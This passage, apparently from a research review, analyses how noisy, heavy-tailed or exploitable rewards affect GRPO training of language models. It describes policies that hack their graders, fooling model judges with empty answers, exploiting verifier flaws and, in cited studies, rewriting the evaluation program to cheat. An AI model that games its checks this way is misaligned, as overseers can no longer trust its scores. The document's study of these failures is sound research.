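| All tests for one answer | 0.864 | 0.863 | 0.866 | 0.835 |
| Each result separately | 0.854 | 0.852 | 0.875 | 0.864 |

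Flipping the whole group lowered performance by at most about one point, while flipping answers or single results separately lowered it by roughly two to five. Most settings had only one or two seeds, so the sizes of these drops are uncertain, but for both policies the two kinds of group-level flip did less harm than the two kinds of separate flip.

Plesner and colleagues explain why flipping all the grades in a group together has little effect. A flip turns every score r into 1 − r, which reverses each answer's distance from the mean but doesn't change the standard deviation, so every advantage keeps its size and changes sign. With a 10 per cent flip rate, the group's update is exactly right nine times in ten and exactly reversed the rest of the time, which averages to 0.8 times the clean update.

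Flipping the grades of single answers also creates updates where there should be none. If all eight answers in a group are right, correct grades give no update, and neither does flipping the whole group. But if each grade flips independently with a 10 per cent chance, the group contains at least one flipped grade 57 per cent of the time, and the resulting update is pure noise. This happens more often as training succeeds and more groups are entirely right. J is 0.8 for both kinds of flip, so J alone does not determine how much a policy loses.

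Lv and colleagues flipped grades for whole questions because they thought flipping single answers would only make rewards sparser and slow convergence, with little effect on the final score. In the paper's main text they argue this without testing it, and Plesner and colleagues' results suggest otherwise.

Plesner and colleagues also raised the rate of whole-group flips for Qwen3-8B. Averaged over two late evaluations, the score stayed within one point of the clean score up to 20 per cent noise, fell 2.0 points below it at 30 per cent, and dropped substantially from 40 per cent. The paper's title suggests more certainty than the data allow, as they acknowledge in the abstract. At 20 per cent noise, the 95 per cent interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. All these scores come from the same 90 validation problems.

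### Why the losses differ so much

The results appear to conflict partly because the experiments flipped grades in different ways. Lv and colleagues applied their 40 per cent rate per question, while Rad, El Mansouri and Shen and their colleagues flipped the grades of individual answers. Claims that 40 per cent noise is harmless and that 20 per cent is fatal therefore refer to different kinds of noise under different algorithms.

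Differences in training length probably explain much of the rest. At J = 0.6, a run needs nearly three times as many groups as a clean run to get an equally clear signal. Shen and colleagues' curves cover 100 steps, while Rad and colleagues' runs last 1,410. Over 100 steps, a run that is learning slowly can look like one that has failed, but only a longer run could show whether that happened here.

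The *KL penalty* probably explains little of the loss when its weight is small. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that, with a penalty, noisy grades lead to a strictly worse final policy, and Gupta and Joshi infer that longer training need not close the gap. This is right in principle, but the size of the gap depends on the penalty. For Dr. GRPO, the best policy under a penalty of weight β multiplies the reference model's odds of a right answer by e^{J/β}. With β = 0.01 and J = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000, which would raise a 30 per cent chance of a right answer to 99.99 per cent. At these values, the penalty's effect on the best policy explains almost none of a 30-point loss. The losses are more likely to come from noisy updates and limited training, or from poor transfer to the test problems.

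The lack of *ratio clipping* seems to have lowered El Mansouri and colleagues' scores. In a 50-step test on Llama-3.2-1B, adding PPO-style clipping raised the scores of uncorrected runs by about 6 points at each of three noise levels. But clipping hardly changed how much extra noise hurt. Lowering J from 0.7 to 0.3 reduced scores by 9.5 points without clipping and 8.4 with it. The test had no run with correct grades, so clipping may simply have improved training in general.

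*Model family* affects how well a model tolerates flipped grades, but studies disagree about which families do better. Lv and colleagues found Qwen2.5-3B as tolerant as the 7B model and Llama-3.1-8B much less so, and they conclude that tolerance requires strong reasoning ability before training. In El Mansouri and colleagues' runs at J = 0.3, Llama-3.2-3B lost 0.2 points and Qwen3-4B lost 27.4. Gupta and Joshi cite work by Egashira and colleagues in which random errors mostly delayed learning, but rejecting half of all right answers lowered the final score of an OLMo model. There is little evidence from outside the Qwen family. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model.

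Contaminated benchmarks can make a noisy reward look better than it is. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, reconstructed the rest of 54.6 per cent of the problems, evidently because it had seen many of them before. Llama-3.1-8B managed 3.8 per cent. In another study they cite, training the Qwen model on completely random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The random-reward gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer competition. Researchers still disagree about whether the gains come from memorised problems, from the way clipping reinforces the model's existing tendencies, or from the strength of the model.

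Lv and colleagues used a different model, Qwen2.5-7B, so these figures do not carry over directly, but one of their own experiments raises the same doubt. They rewarded the policy for phrases such as "First I need to" without checking its answers, and it still peaked at 70.21 per cent on MATH-500 before declining. That peak is within two points of the run with 40 per cent flips, so the noisy run's high score is a poor measure of how much the policy learned from the grades. Most of the rise from 5 per cent may have come from bringing out abilities the model already had.

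### Which runs collapsed

Papers use "collapse" for several outcomes, and only one of these experiments clearly shows true performance falling to near zero.

| Run described as a collapse | J | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Rad and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO | −0.1 | Fell from about 12.8% to 0.16%: a true collapse |
| Shen and colleagues, unnamed model, GRPO | 0.6 | No meaningful learning in 100 steps |
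| Lv and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | 0 | Failed to learn, as the theory predicts |
| Lv and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B, PPO | 0.4 | Collapse according to Gupta and Joshi, who give no score |

The runs by El Mansouri and colleagues ended at lower scores, some possibly below the starting score. Plesner and colleagues' 10 per cent runs ended far above the untrained models, which scored 0.487 and 0.609. No GRPO run in these experiments fell to near zero while J was positive.

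Only the Llama-3.1-8B result conflicts with the theory, since J = 0.4 should only slow learning. The model may be unstable for other reasons. When Plesner and colleagues trained it with GRPO on correct grades, its validation reward peaked at 0.658 and then fell to 0.505, so the late decline can occur without noisy grades. With 10 per cent of groups flipped, the reward peaked at 0.651 and ended at 0.542.

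Training on noisy grades can also damage a model's performance outside the training task. Gupta and Joshi report that when Cai and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on noisy grades without correction, its score on ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, fell from 73.9 to 43.9. Some of the noise in that study depended on the format of the answer, so random flips may not be the whole cause. Apart from Lv and colleagues' science questions, the experiments on Python and mathematics tested models only on the kind of problem they were trained on, so they would have missed a loss like this.

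## Training experiments with heavy-tailed noise

Flipping grades introduces errors but not extreme scores, so testing whether extreme scores destabilise GRPO requires training a policy on rewards with added noise that occasionally takes very large values. Li and colleagues did this for mathematics in their multi-agent paper, and Zhang and colleagues did it for dialogue.

### Two agents and a noisy reward model

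In the multi-agent experiment, two language models work on the same problem. Each writes an answer, then criticises the other's, then rewrites its own in response to the criticism. Li and colleagues trained instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 1.5B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on 7,500 problems from MATH, and added Cauchy noise to the reward model's scores.

The Cauchy distribution is Student's t-distribution with one degree of freedom. It has a bell-shaped centre, but the probability of a value larger than x falls only about as fast as 1/x. With a scale of 1, about 6 per cent of draws exceed 10 in absolute value and 0.6 per cent exceed 100. Large values are so common that the distribution has no mean. The average of a thousand draws varies as much as a single draw, so averaging more samples doesn't reduce the noise.

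The noise that Li and colleagues actually used is much less extreme. According to the settings in their appendix, it affects 20 per cent of groups, is always positive, and has no spikes above 10. The Cauchy scale is 1, and a separate factor multiplies the noise by 10. If each spike is ten times a Cauchy draw, capped at 10, then half of all spikes are exactly 10 and the average is about 7.2. Because the noise is bounded, it has a finite mean and variance and is not heavy-tailed in the strict sense.

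GRPO's normalisation already limits the advantage of an outlier, so the cut-off matters less. The experiment can still test what outliers do to GRPO, provided that the cut-off of 10 is large compared with the usual spread within a group.

A bigger limitation is that the noise always goes to the answer that already has the highest score, because the settings give the target as the group's maximum. The noise therefore never promotes a bad answer over a good one. In the earlier group of eight scores between 0.1 and 0.9, a spike of 10 on the best answer raises its advantage from +1.46 to +2.64 and lowers the second-best answer's from +1.10 to −0.27, but the update still reinforces the best answer most. The correlation between the correct and corrupted advantages is 0.61, whereas it would be −0.49 if the same spike landed on the worst answer.

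Even spikes on randomly chosen answers would do limited damage. If every answer in a group is equally likely to receive the spike, very large spikes give each one an average advantage of zero, so the group pushes the policy in no consistent direction. Spikes in 20 per cent of groups would therefore shrink the expected update by about a fifth. For Dr. GRPO, random flips with J = 0.8 have the same average effect, and they lowered the scores of El Mansouri and colleagues' policies by 3 to 6 points on school mathematics. Spikes on the best answer should do less damage than random ones.

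These calculations assume that GRPO normalises rewards within each group, whereas Li and colleagues describe normalising over a batch. If that batch were larger than a group, each spike would disturb more answers but reduce the contrast between them less.

### Results with and without the robust estimator

Li and colleagues compare standard GRPO with a variant that replaces the mean in the advantage formula with a robust estimate. The results table labels the runs Group A, B and C without defining these labels, which are unrelated to GRPO's groups of answers. Each model appears under exactly two labels, which suggests that the labels stand for pairs of agents: the two Qwen models in A, Llama and the larger Qwen in B, and Llama and the smaller Qwen in C.

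The table gives accuracy in per cent on MATH500, which resembles the training problems, and on AMC23, a set of competition problems.

| Model | Group | MATH500, untrained | MATH500, GRPO | MATH500, robust | AMC23, untrained | AMC23, GRPO | AMC23, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | A | 35.8 | 56.0 | 56.6 | 30.0 | 22.5 | 32.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | C | 35.8 | 55.0 | 55.6 | 30.0 | 22.5 | 27.5 |
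| Llama 3.1 8B | B | 32.6 | 49.4 | 51.0 | 5.0 | 20.0 | 22.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | C | 32.6 | 49.2 | 50.4 | 5.0 | 22.5 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | A | 68.0 | 77.6 | 77.6 | 37.5 | 50.0 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | B | 68.0 | 77.4 | 77.4 | 37.5 | 52.5 | 57.7 |

On MATH500, standard GRPO worked well despite the noise, raising the smaller Qwen model's score by about 20 points, Llama's by about 17 and the larger Qwen model's by almost 10. The robust variant scored 0 to 1.6 points higher than standard GRPO. For the smaller Qwen model, the difference was 0.6 points, or three problems out of 500. As in Lv and colleagues' experiments, the gains over the untrained models may partly reflect abilities the models already had, so they may overstate how much the models learned from the reward.

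AMC23 gives a more favourable picture, and Li and colleagues single out the smaller Qwen model's rise from 22.5 to 32.5 per cent. The test has only 40 problems, so ten points are four more correct answers. Suppose the robust model solved the same nine problems as the baseline and four others, which is the strongest evidence those two scores could provide. A two-sided sign test would still give a p-value of 0.125. (Scores on 40 problems move in steps of 2.5, so the 57.7 in the last row is probably a misprint for 57.5.)

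Li and colleagues do not report repeated runs with different random seeds for these models, but their dual-channel paper does for others. Its standard deviations over three runs on AMC23 are between about 1 and 4 points, so a gap of ten points would be unusual by that measure. The robust variant also scored higher on AMC23 in all six comparisons, which is hard to dismiss entirely. But these provide less evidence than six independent comparisons would, because they all use the same 40 problems and each training run may have produced two of the models.

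The pattern is weaker on the other tests. The robust variant scored 0.7 to 2.3 points higher on Minerva, a set of quantitative science questions, and between 0.8 points lower and 2.9 points higher on the Gaokao problems. On AIME24, a 30-problem competition, the larger Qwen model in Group A solved two fewer problems with the robust variant (10.0 per cent) than with standard GRPO (16.7 per cent). Li and colleagues' statement that their method "consistently improves accuracy" is too strong for these results.

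It is also unclear how much of any improvement comes from the robust estimator. Li and colleagues write that the baseline matches their collaboration setting but "replaces ARE/DACR with standard GRPO", so it may lack both the estimator (ARE) and the three-stage protocol (DACR). In a separate test of the protocol, the larger Qwen model scored 47.5 per cent on AMC23 when the agents answered independently and 60 per cent with all three stages. This 12.5-point gain is larger than any AMC23 gain in the table. If the baseline agents did not criticise each other's answers, the protocol alone could account for the improvement.

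The main results include no run trained on scores without added noise, so they show how the two methods compare under noise but not how much the noise hurt either of them. The baseline's 56.0 per cent is compatible with a drop of 15 points or with no drop at all.

### Looking for oscillation or divergence

Li and colleagues warn of oscillation and divergence, but for the mathematics runs they report final accuracy and no training curves. Training could therefore have oscillated without this being detectable in the results. The MATH500 scores do rule out a run that diverged and never recovered, since that would have shown in the final accuracy.

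The closest result to a decline is the smaller Qwen model's score on AMC23, which fell from 30.0 to 22.5 per cent with standard GRPO. This is a loss of three problems, and the same model gained 20 points on MATH500. The robust variant also finished one problem below the untrained model in Group C.

The paper does include reward curves for a different task, in which a vision-language model steers a simulated drone by following written instructions. The robust variant earned higher training rewards than the GRPO baseline. Li and colleagues take this as a sign of more stable optimisation, but rewards can be higher without being steadier. The paper does not mention adding noise in this experiment, and the baseline improved on the untrained model. In unfamiliar validation environments, 1.3 per cent of flights ended within 20 metres of the target before training, compared with 3.7 per cent with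 GRPO and 6.3 per cent with the robust variant.

Two further tests vary the amount of noise in the mathematics experiment. The first changes the share of groups that contain noise, with 20 per cent of the answers in each of those groups contaminated. The second changes the share of contaminated answers within a group. Li and colleagues conclude from accuracy on MATH500 that their method's performance falls gradually as noise increases and stays ahead of the baseline throughout. Varying the amount of noise is a good design, because damage that grows with the noise is more likely to be caused by it. But these tests also measure only final accuracy, not how training progressed.

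The second test also does not make the outliers steadily worse. When several answers in a group get equally large spikes, the group behaves as if a 0/1 verifier had accepted those answers and rejected the rest. In a group of eight, two contaminated answers get advantages of about +1.73 each, and four get about +1 each. Each contaminated answer therefore becomes less of an outlier as spikes are added, and the experiment becomes more like the flipped-grade experiments.

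### The source cited for divergence

Li and colleagues cite a paper on a different problem to support the claim about oscillation and divergence. In *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) study how accurately a small group's mean estimates the policy's true success rate on a question. Their main theorems assume correct 0/1 grades and advantages computed by subtracting the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation.

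Over all groups, the estimate is right on average. GRPO learns nothing from groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, however, and Yang and colleagues show that the estimate is biased among the groups that remain. Write p for the policy's success rate and p̂ for the share of right answers in a group of G. The average of p̂ over mixed groups is

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat p \mid \text{mixed}] = \frac{p\,(1-p^{G-1})}{1-(1-p)^G-p^G}$$

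If the policy answers a question correctly with probability p = 0.1, 43 per cent of groups of eight contain no right answer and drop out. In the remaining groups, the average share of right answers is 17.6 per cent instead of 10, so the average advantage is too low by 0.076. The error has the opposite sign on questions that the policy usually gets right. It is zero when p is one half, and near that point it shrinks as groups get larger.

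As a result, right answers to hard questions get too little credit. In this example, a right answer should have an advantage of 0.90 but gets 0.79 on average. Nearly all of this shortfall arises because the answer's score is compared with a mean that includes it, which multiplies the advantage by 7/8. Yang and colleagues also prove that wrong answers to easy questions get too small a penalty, and they extend the analysis to scores anywhere between 0 and 1 and to division by the standard deviation.

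None of these theorems involves heavy tails, grading errors or divergence. Yang and colleagues say that the bias can harm training stability, but in their main experiments they trained every method until its performance reached a stable plateau. With Qwen3-4B-Base, standard GRPO averaged 46.5 per cent on five mathematics tests, compared with 48.7 per cent when they reweighted the advantages to correct the bias. This is evidence that the bias modestly lowers accuracy in a stable run. In the dual-channel paper, Li and colleagues treat this bias as separate from sensitivity to outliers.

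### Guarantees that need a finite mean

The multi-agent paper also proves bounds on the robust estimator's distance from the true mean, μ. One set of results assumes that the scores have finite variance, while the other allows infinite variance but requires a finite mean and a finite average of |X − μ|^{1+ε} for some ε > 0. Cauchy noise satisfies neither condition, so the theorems do not cover the distribution the experiment is named after.

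The spikes with the cut-off do have a finite mean, but the theorems are about estimating the average of the noisy scores, while GRPO needs the average of the scores without the noise. Positive spikes raise the noisy average, so an estimator that converges to it is biased upwards. The theorems also assume independent samples, but a spike that always goes to the highest score in a group depends on the other scores.

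In Li and colleagues' simulations, the kind of noise determined whether a robust estimate of the mean was more accurate than the ordinary mean. One simulation replaced about 5 per cent of normally distributed samples with values 100 above or below the true mean. With 200 samples, the ordinary mean was off by 1.28 on average and the robust estimate by 0.10. On two heavy-tailed distributions without added outliers, the ordinary mean was more accurate. Its average error was 0.44 on a skewed log-normal distribution, against 2.44 for the robust estimate, and 0.41 against 1.33 on a symmetric Pareto distribution with infinite variance. With 5,000 samples, the ordinary mean's errors were much smaller, and the robust estimate's had hardly changed. The paper's text nevertheless lists both distributions among those where the robust estimator helps most.

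A robust estimator tends to follow the bulk of the data. In the log-normal case, rare large values pull the mean well above the bulk, and the estimator discards those values. That helps when they are errors, but here they are part of the distribution.

### Heavy tails made by a power transformation

Zhang and colleagues also trained with GRPO and included the control that the Cauchy experiment lacks. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on dialogue, then trained it for up to 1,500 steps against a 0.5-billion-parameter reward model. Every ten steps, a stronger reward model not used in training scored the policy's answers to 128 held-out prompts. These scores stood in for true quality.

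They made the training scores heavy-tailed by replacing each score r with

$$\tilde r = \text{sign}(r)\,|r|^{\kappa}$$

where κ was 1, 6, 8 or 10. At κ = 1 the scores do not change, so that run is the control. At κ = 8, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 3 becomes 6,561, while 0.5 shrinks to 0.004. If the original scores have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the tail parameter θ of the new ones is 2/κ, or one quarter at κ = 8, which is low enough to allow heavy tails.

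With the usual KL penalty and κ above 1, the training score generally kept rising as the policy moved away from its starting point, while the stronger model's score rose at first and then fell sharply. Zhang and colleagues call this divergence between the training score and quality a collapse, though it is not a fall to zero or a numerical blow-up. They report that the divergence became clearer as κ increased. Since the rest of the setup stayed the same, this is the most direct evidence that heavier tails can make a GRPO run go wrong.

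The explanation is less certain. Zhang and colleagues argue that occasional extreme scores dominate the gradient and cause abrupt changes in the policy. GRPO's normalisation limits how far that can go. The transformation has another effect, which a group of four answers with scores of 2, 1, 0.5 and 0 illustrates:

| Original score | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage at κ = 1 | +1.52 | +0.17 | −0.51 | −1.18 |
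| Advantage at κ = 8 | +1.73 | −0.57 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

The transformation keeps the order of the scores but removes nearly all of the distinction between the other three answers. GRPO then mostly reinforces the single answer that the reward model scores highest. Such answers are the most likely to score well because of a flaw in the reward model, so a policy that learns mainly from them may exploit those flaws sooner. The transformed scores are also a fixed function of the original ones, with no random noise, so whatever earns an extreme score will earn it again.

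To check that the result did not depend on the transformation, Zhang and colleagues added random noise from a Weibull distribution shifted to have a mean of zero. They report the same unstable behaviour under the KL penalty. This experiment is closer to the original hypothesis, and its result is harder to explain as exploitation of the noise, because a policy cannot learn to trigger random noise. The policy might still have exploited the underlying reward model, or drifted because of many misdirected updates.

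Replacing the KL penalty with a Rényi penalty, which more heavily punishes large increases in the probability of individual answers, largely prevented the decline at the same tail weight. Heavy tails alone were therefore not enough to cause the failure. However, part of the benefit may come from a stronger penalty overall. Zhang and colleagues gave both penalties a weight of 1, and Rényi divergence of order above 1 is at least as large as KL divergence for the same change in the policy.

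The experiment is relevant to GRPO, but only indirectly to reasoning. The task was dialogue, and quality was measured by another reward model, which can also be flawed. A KL penalty weight of 1 is also 100 times the weight that El Mansouri and colleagues used for mathematics, and some reasoning recipes have no KL penalty at all. Such runs would have little or no penalty to restrain a policy that had begun to exploit its grader.

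## Collapses observed with real graders, and their causes

Training has also gone wrong in experiments where nobody corrupted the scores. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) replaced the verifier with a process reward model, and *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) used a language model that answers yes or no as the grader. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model to catch right answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. Wang gave agents a bonus for predicting what they would observe next.

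| Paper | Policy | Trouble began | True score | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrawal and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Not reported | 31.2% on GSM8K | 71.1% with a rule-based verifier |
| Li, Wu and Liu | Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | About step 200 | 15.4% on MATH, mean of ten runs | 19.0% with a hardened judge |
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | About step 450 | 55.6% over six tests at the best checkpoint, then a decline | 55.0% with rules alone |
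| Wang | Qwen3-4B | About step 45 | 0.7% of household tasks | 42.9% without the bonus |

Only Wang's run is a collapse in the strict sense, with true performance near zero.

### A process reward model as the only grader

Agrawal and colleagues trained on mathematics problems with groups of eight answers. A process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, scored each step from 0 to 1. The score for the whole answer was the product of its step scores, and no verifier checked the final result.

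Gupta and Joshi compared two separate training runs. The run with a verifier finished at 71.11 per cent on GSM8K and 39.8 per cent on MATH-500, while the run with the process reward model finished at 31.16 and 14.2 per cent. They list the GSM8K difference as a fall, but the comparison does not include the untrained model. In their multi-agent paper, Li, Tian and colleagues measured 35.8 per cent on MATH-500 for the same model before training. Their test settings may differ from Gupta and Joshi's, but the gap between 35.8 and 14.2 per cent is large enough to suggest that the process reward model made the policy much worse.

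The policy apparently learned to write in a style that the grader scores highly. High-scoring wrong answers were longer than low-scoring ones, had more steps and reused the same stylistic words. The product of 20 step scores of 0.95 is only 0.36, so a long answer gets a high product only if nearly every step scores close to 1.

A second process reward model, Math-Shepherd, gave this policy's answers an average score of 0.03, while the one used in training gave them 0.51. The averages were 0.14 and 0.20 for a policy trained with Agrawal and colleagues' own method, VeriGate, which uses the process reward model only when the verifier rejects all eight answers. Both policies solved fewer than 2 per cent of the problems in this comparison, so the score of 0.51 does not reflect more right answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar result from Tiwari and colleagues, who trained a policy with GRPO against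 a process reward model. Rephrasing that policy's answers removed 43 per cent of the gain in reward, so much of the gain came from wording.

In the paper's training curves, the process reward rises quickly while the verifier's score stays flat. The curves cover only problems that a policy still failed after a first pass of training, and the true score on these problems stayed near zero under every method. The curves are good evidence that the process reward can rise without any progress, but they don't show when the main run began to deteriorate.

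Several variations on the experiment did little or no damage:

- *A larger policy.* Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 92.0 per cent on GSM8K with the process reward model and 92.3 with the verifier. Size may not be the only reason, because this run updated a small set of added weights instead of the whole model and allowed answers four times as long.
- *A different process reward model.* Training with Math-Shepherd gave 36.2 per cent on MATH-500, although Agrawal and colleagues consider it the weaker grader.
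- *A verifier in charge.* When the process reward model scored only the groups whose answers had all failed, the smaller policy reached 71.0 per cent on GSM8K.
- *Hard problems only.* The smaller policy trained on 2,969 problems that it had been failing, with the original process reward model as the only grader. It scored 64.5 per cent on GSM8K, compared with 49.4 for a policy trained on the same problems with the verifier.

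The last result is the most surprising, because that run used the same policy, grader and scoring rule as the failed one. Using a process reward model as the sole grader is therefore risky, but it doesn't always ruin the policy. Heavy tails cannot explain the failure either, since the score is a product of numbers between 0 and 1 and so stays in that range.

### Model judges

Li, Wu and Liu trained a very small policy on 500 MATH problems for 500 steps, in groups of four answers, using ten seeds. Each run produced 8,000 answers. They gave each answer to a 30-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B, along with the problem and the reference answer, and rewarded the policy when the judge's verdict was "yes".

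Here a run counts as collapsed if the judge wrongly accepted at least 200 answers, or 2.5 per cent of the total. Five of the ten runs collapsed. The average was 655 false positives per run and the median was 168, so a few bad runs account for most of them. The average count passed 200 near step 200. Most of the wrongly accepted answers, on MATH and on a second dataset, contained no solution at all.

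On the second dataset, GSM8K, three of ten runs collapsed by the same count, but this definition covers very different cases. In one run, the judge wrongly accepted 5,629 answers, and only 7 per cent of its rewards went to correct answers. In the other two, it wrongly accepted 275 and 236, and about 80 per cent of its rewards went to correct answers.

Li, Wu and Liu fine-tuned the judge to reject known tricks, left the rest of the setup unchanged and ran ten more seeds on each dataset. No run collapsed, and the average number of false positives on MATH fell from 655 to 42. This is the strongest evidence that the judge caused the earlier failures.

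The effect on accuracy is less certain. Mean true accuracy on MATH was 15.4 per cent with the original judge and 19.0 per cent with the hardened one, but the accuracy check counts an answer as right if the reference appears anywhere in it. The hardened judge had 42 false positives and gave 88 per cent of its rewards to right answers, so it rewarded only about 300 right answers per run, or 4 per cent of all answers. Either the judge rejected most right answers or the accuracy check counted many wrong ones as right. Li, Wu and Liu treat the accuracy figures as evidence only of the direction of the difference.

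Grading errors may not explain all of the shortening in answers. With the original judge, five of the ten MATH runs ended with answers averaging fewer than 30 words. With the hardened judge, two runs still did, even though false positives were rare in every run with that judge.

Changing the policy or the judge changed the outcome:

| Policy | Judge | Runs | Result on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 | 96, 164 and 191 false positives, all below the threshold |
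| Qwen2.5-0.5B | General-verifier, which writes out its reasoning | 5 | All collapsed; about half of all answers were false positives |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Omni-Judge | Not stated | No collapse |

General-verifier sometimes completed an unfinished solution in its own reasoning and then approved it. Omni-Judge also had weaknesses, but the small policy never wrote text that triggered them.

Huang and colleagues graded each answer with a rule-based checker first, then used a 1.5-billion-parameter model verifier to judge only the answers that the rules had rejected. In their audit, fine-tuning the verifier raised its recall on those answers from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73, but the fine-tuned version was the one that failed in training.

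GPT-4o graded answers to 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint to show when the fine-tuned verifier failed. GPT-4o's score agreed with the training reward until about step 450. The training reward then jumped, and GPT-4o's score later fell steeply. The policy had learned to produce answers with almost no content, or meaningless text, that the verifier accepted. The best checkpoint still scored 55.6 per cent, slightly above the 55.0 per cent reached with rules alone, so a table of best checkpoints does not show the decline. With the same verifier before fine-tuning, the best checkpoint reached 57.3 per cent and training showed no sign of exploitation.

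The untrained verifier is still unsafe, because simple tricks often fooled it in separate tests. Huang and colleagues suspect that the policy was too weak to find them. They also trained with xVerify-3B, which gives a verdict without writing out reasoning, and its scores stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout. They recommend such verifiers because an answer has no intermediate reasoning to steer. However, the yes-or-no judge in Li, Wu and Liu's experiment also gave its verdict immediately, and small policies repeatedly exploited it. xVerify's specialised training may matter more than the missing reasoning.

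A judge's accuracy roughly predicts the results of training. Gupta and Joshi report a study by Yan and colleagues in which judges that were at most 81 per cent accurate left the policy worse than it started, while judges that were at least 92 per cent accurate improved it. In Plesner and colleagues' programming experiments, the best validation reward was 0.704 with a four-billion-parameter verifier and 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter one.

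A policy can also act as its own grader. In majority-vote training, the most common answer in a group serves as the reference, so a policy can earn full reward by giving the same wrong answer every time. Gupta and Joshi describe one such run in which accuracy fell from 44.0 to 2.4 per cent while the training reward rose.

### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Many of these failures involve what Gupta and Joshi call an *exploitable error*, a false positive that depends on a feature of the answer that the policy can produce often enough for training to reinforce.

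The clearest measurements come from a controlled study by Egashira and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi summarise. Egashira's team trained policies on arithmetic tasks with a checker that also accepted any answer containing a chosen feature. With one feature, accuracy ended at 0.6 per cent instead of 85.6, and with another it levelled off at 64.3 per cent. When a feature earned a reward only half the time, the policy did not exploit it. The drop in accuracy depended on how much the feature raised an answer's reward and how often the policy produced it before training.

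Both factors fit how GRPO works. A policy that honestly solves 80 per cent of its problems loses reward by switching to a shortcut that earns reward half the time, but the same shortcut would increase reward on problems that the policy solves only 10 per cent of the time. The starting frequency matters because the policy has to sample the shortcut before training can reinforce it.

The equation from Rad and colleagues shows why exploitation can appear suddenly. Suppose a share x of a policy's answers uses an exploit, and the exploit raises the average score by a fixed amount. If the standard deviation of the scores stays roughly constant, then

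$$\frac{dx}{dt} \propto x^2(1-x)^2$$

Under this equation, an exploit takes about 90 times as long to spread from one answer in 10,000 to one in 100 as it does from one in 100 to half of all answers. Real language models share weights between prompts, so this ratio shouldn't be taken literally. But an exploit may have been spreading for most of a run by the time it shows up in the average reward, and the step identified as the start of the trouble is usually the step at which it became visible.

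Gupta and Joshi collect further cases in which nobody planted the error:

- Zhao and colleagues trained a policy against a judge that tended to approve stock openings. By the end, 94 per cent of the policy's outputs consisted of one such opening.
- Helff and colleagues used a deterministic checker for logic puzzles that tested only the predicted labels. From about step 250, the policy's reward pulled away from its true performance as it found ways to satisfy the check without working out the rule.
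- Wu and Tang let a policy modify the program that evaluated it. Early attempts failed and the policy stopped trying, but later attempts succeeded. In the end 99.9 per cent of one model's answers cheated, and it solved 1.2 per cent of the problems.
- Khalifa and colleagues gave eight models a similar opportunity, and two learned to use it. They then trained six models on example solutions, 1.2 per cent of which contained cheating. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed.

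Natural false positives can also be harmless. In another study from the survey, Zhang trained a model on Python problems whose tests let some wrong programs pass. Training reward was 8.4 points higher than with better tests, but accuracy on new problems differed by only 0.2 points. The number of wrongly rewarded programs did not grow over 800 steps. The errors were systematic, but the policy apparently found no general way to trigger them.

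This difference affects how laboratories choose their graders. Gupta and Joshi report that the developers of DeepSeek-R1 chose rule-based rewards because they resist exploitation, and they consider the choice sound. *Tülu 3*, which introduced the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", likewise replaced the learned reward model with a programmatic check. Rules still need care, since *Tülu 3* also reports that the method of extracting the final answer can alone shift MATH scores by up to 10 points. Laboratories that choose rules therefore accept that more right answers will be rejected, which mostly slows learning, in return for fewer errors that a policy can exploit.

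### Agents rewarded for accurate predictions

Wang trained agents on household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based environment. Completing a task earned 10 points and failing earned nothing. At each step the agent also predicted what it would see next, and a fixed rule compared the prediction with the actual observation. If Φ_t is the accuracy of the prediction at step t, from 0 to 1, the bonus was

$$r_t = 0.1\,(\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1})$$

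This is a *shaping reward*, an extra reward meant to guide learning when successes are rare. The collapse is a test of what normalisation can do with a small reward that has little to do with the task. It isn't evidence of how often noisy graders ruin training, because the rule scores each prediction against what really happened, with no reward model and no grading noise.

Over a whole episode, the bonus adds up to 0.1 times the change in accuracy between the first and last steps, because the differences in between cancel. The total can therefore never exceed 0.1. But GRPO normalised each step separately instead of the total, so the bonus produced advantages of 5 to 9 in groups where every attempt failed.

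| Policy | First evaluation with no successes | Final success rate | Final success rate without the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Step 30 | 0.0% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | Step 85 | 0.7% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Step 65 | 0.0% | 45.0% |

The two larger policies improved at first, then began to decline between steps 45 and 50. By the end, predictions were perfectly accurate, every episode ran to its 50-step limit and almost none succeeded. The agents had settled into situations where nothing unexpected happened. Failure also led to more failure, because as successes became rarer, more groups contained only failures and the bonus determined more of the updates.

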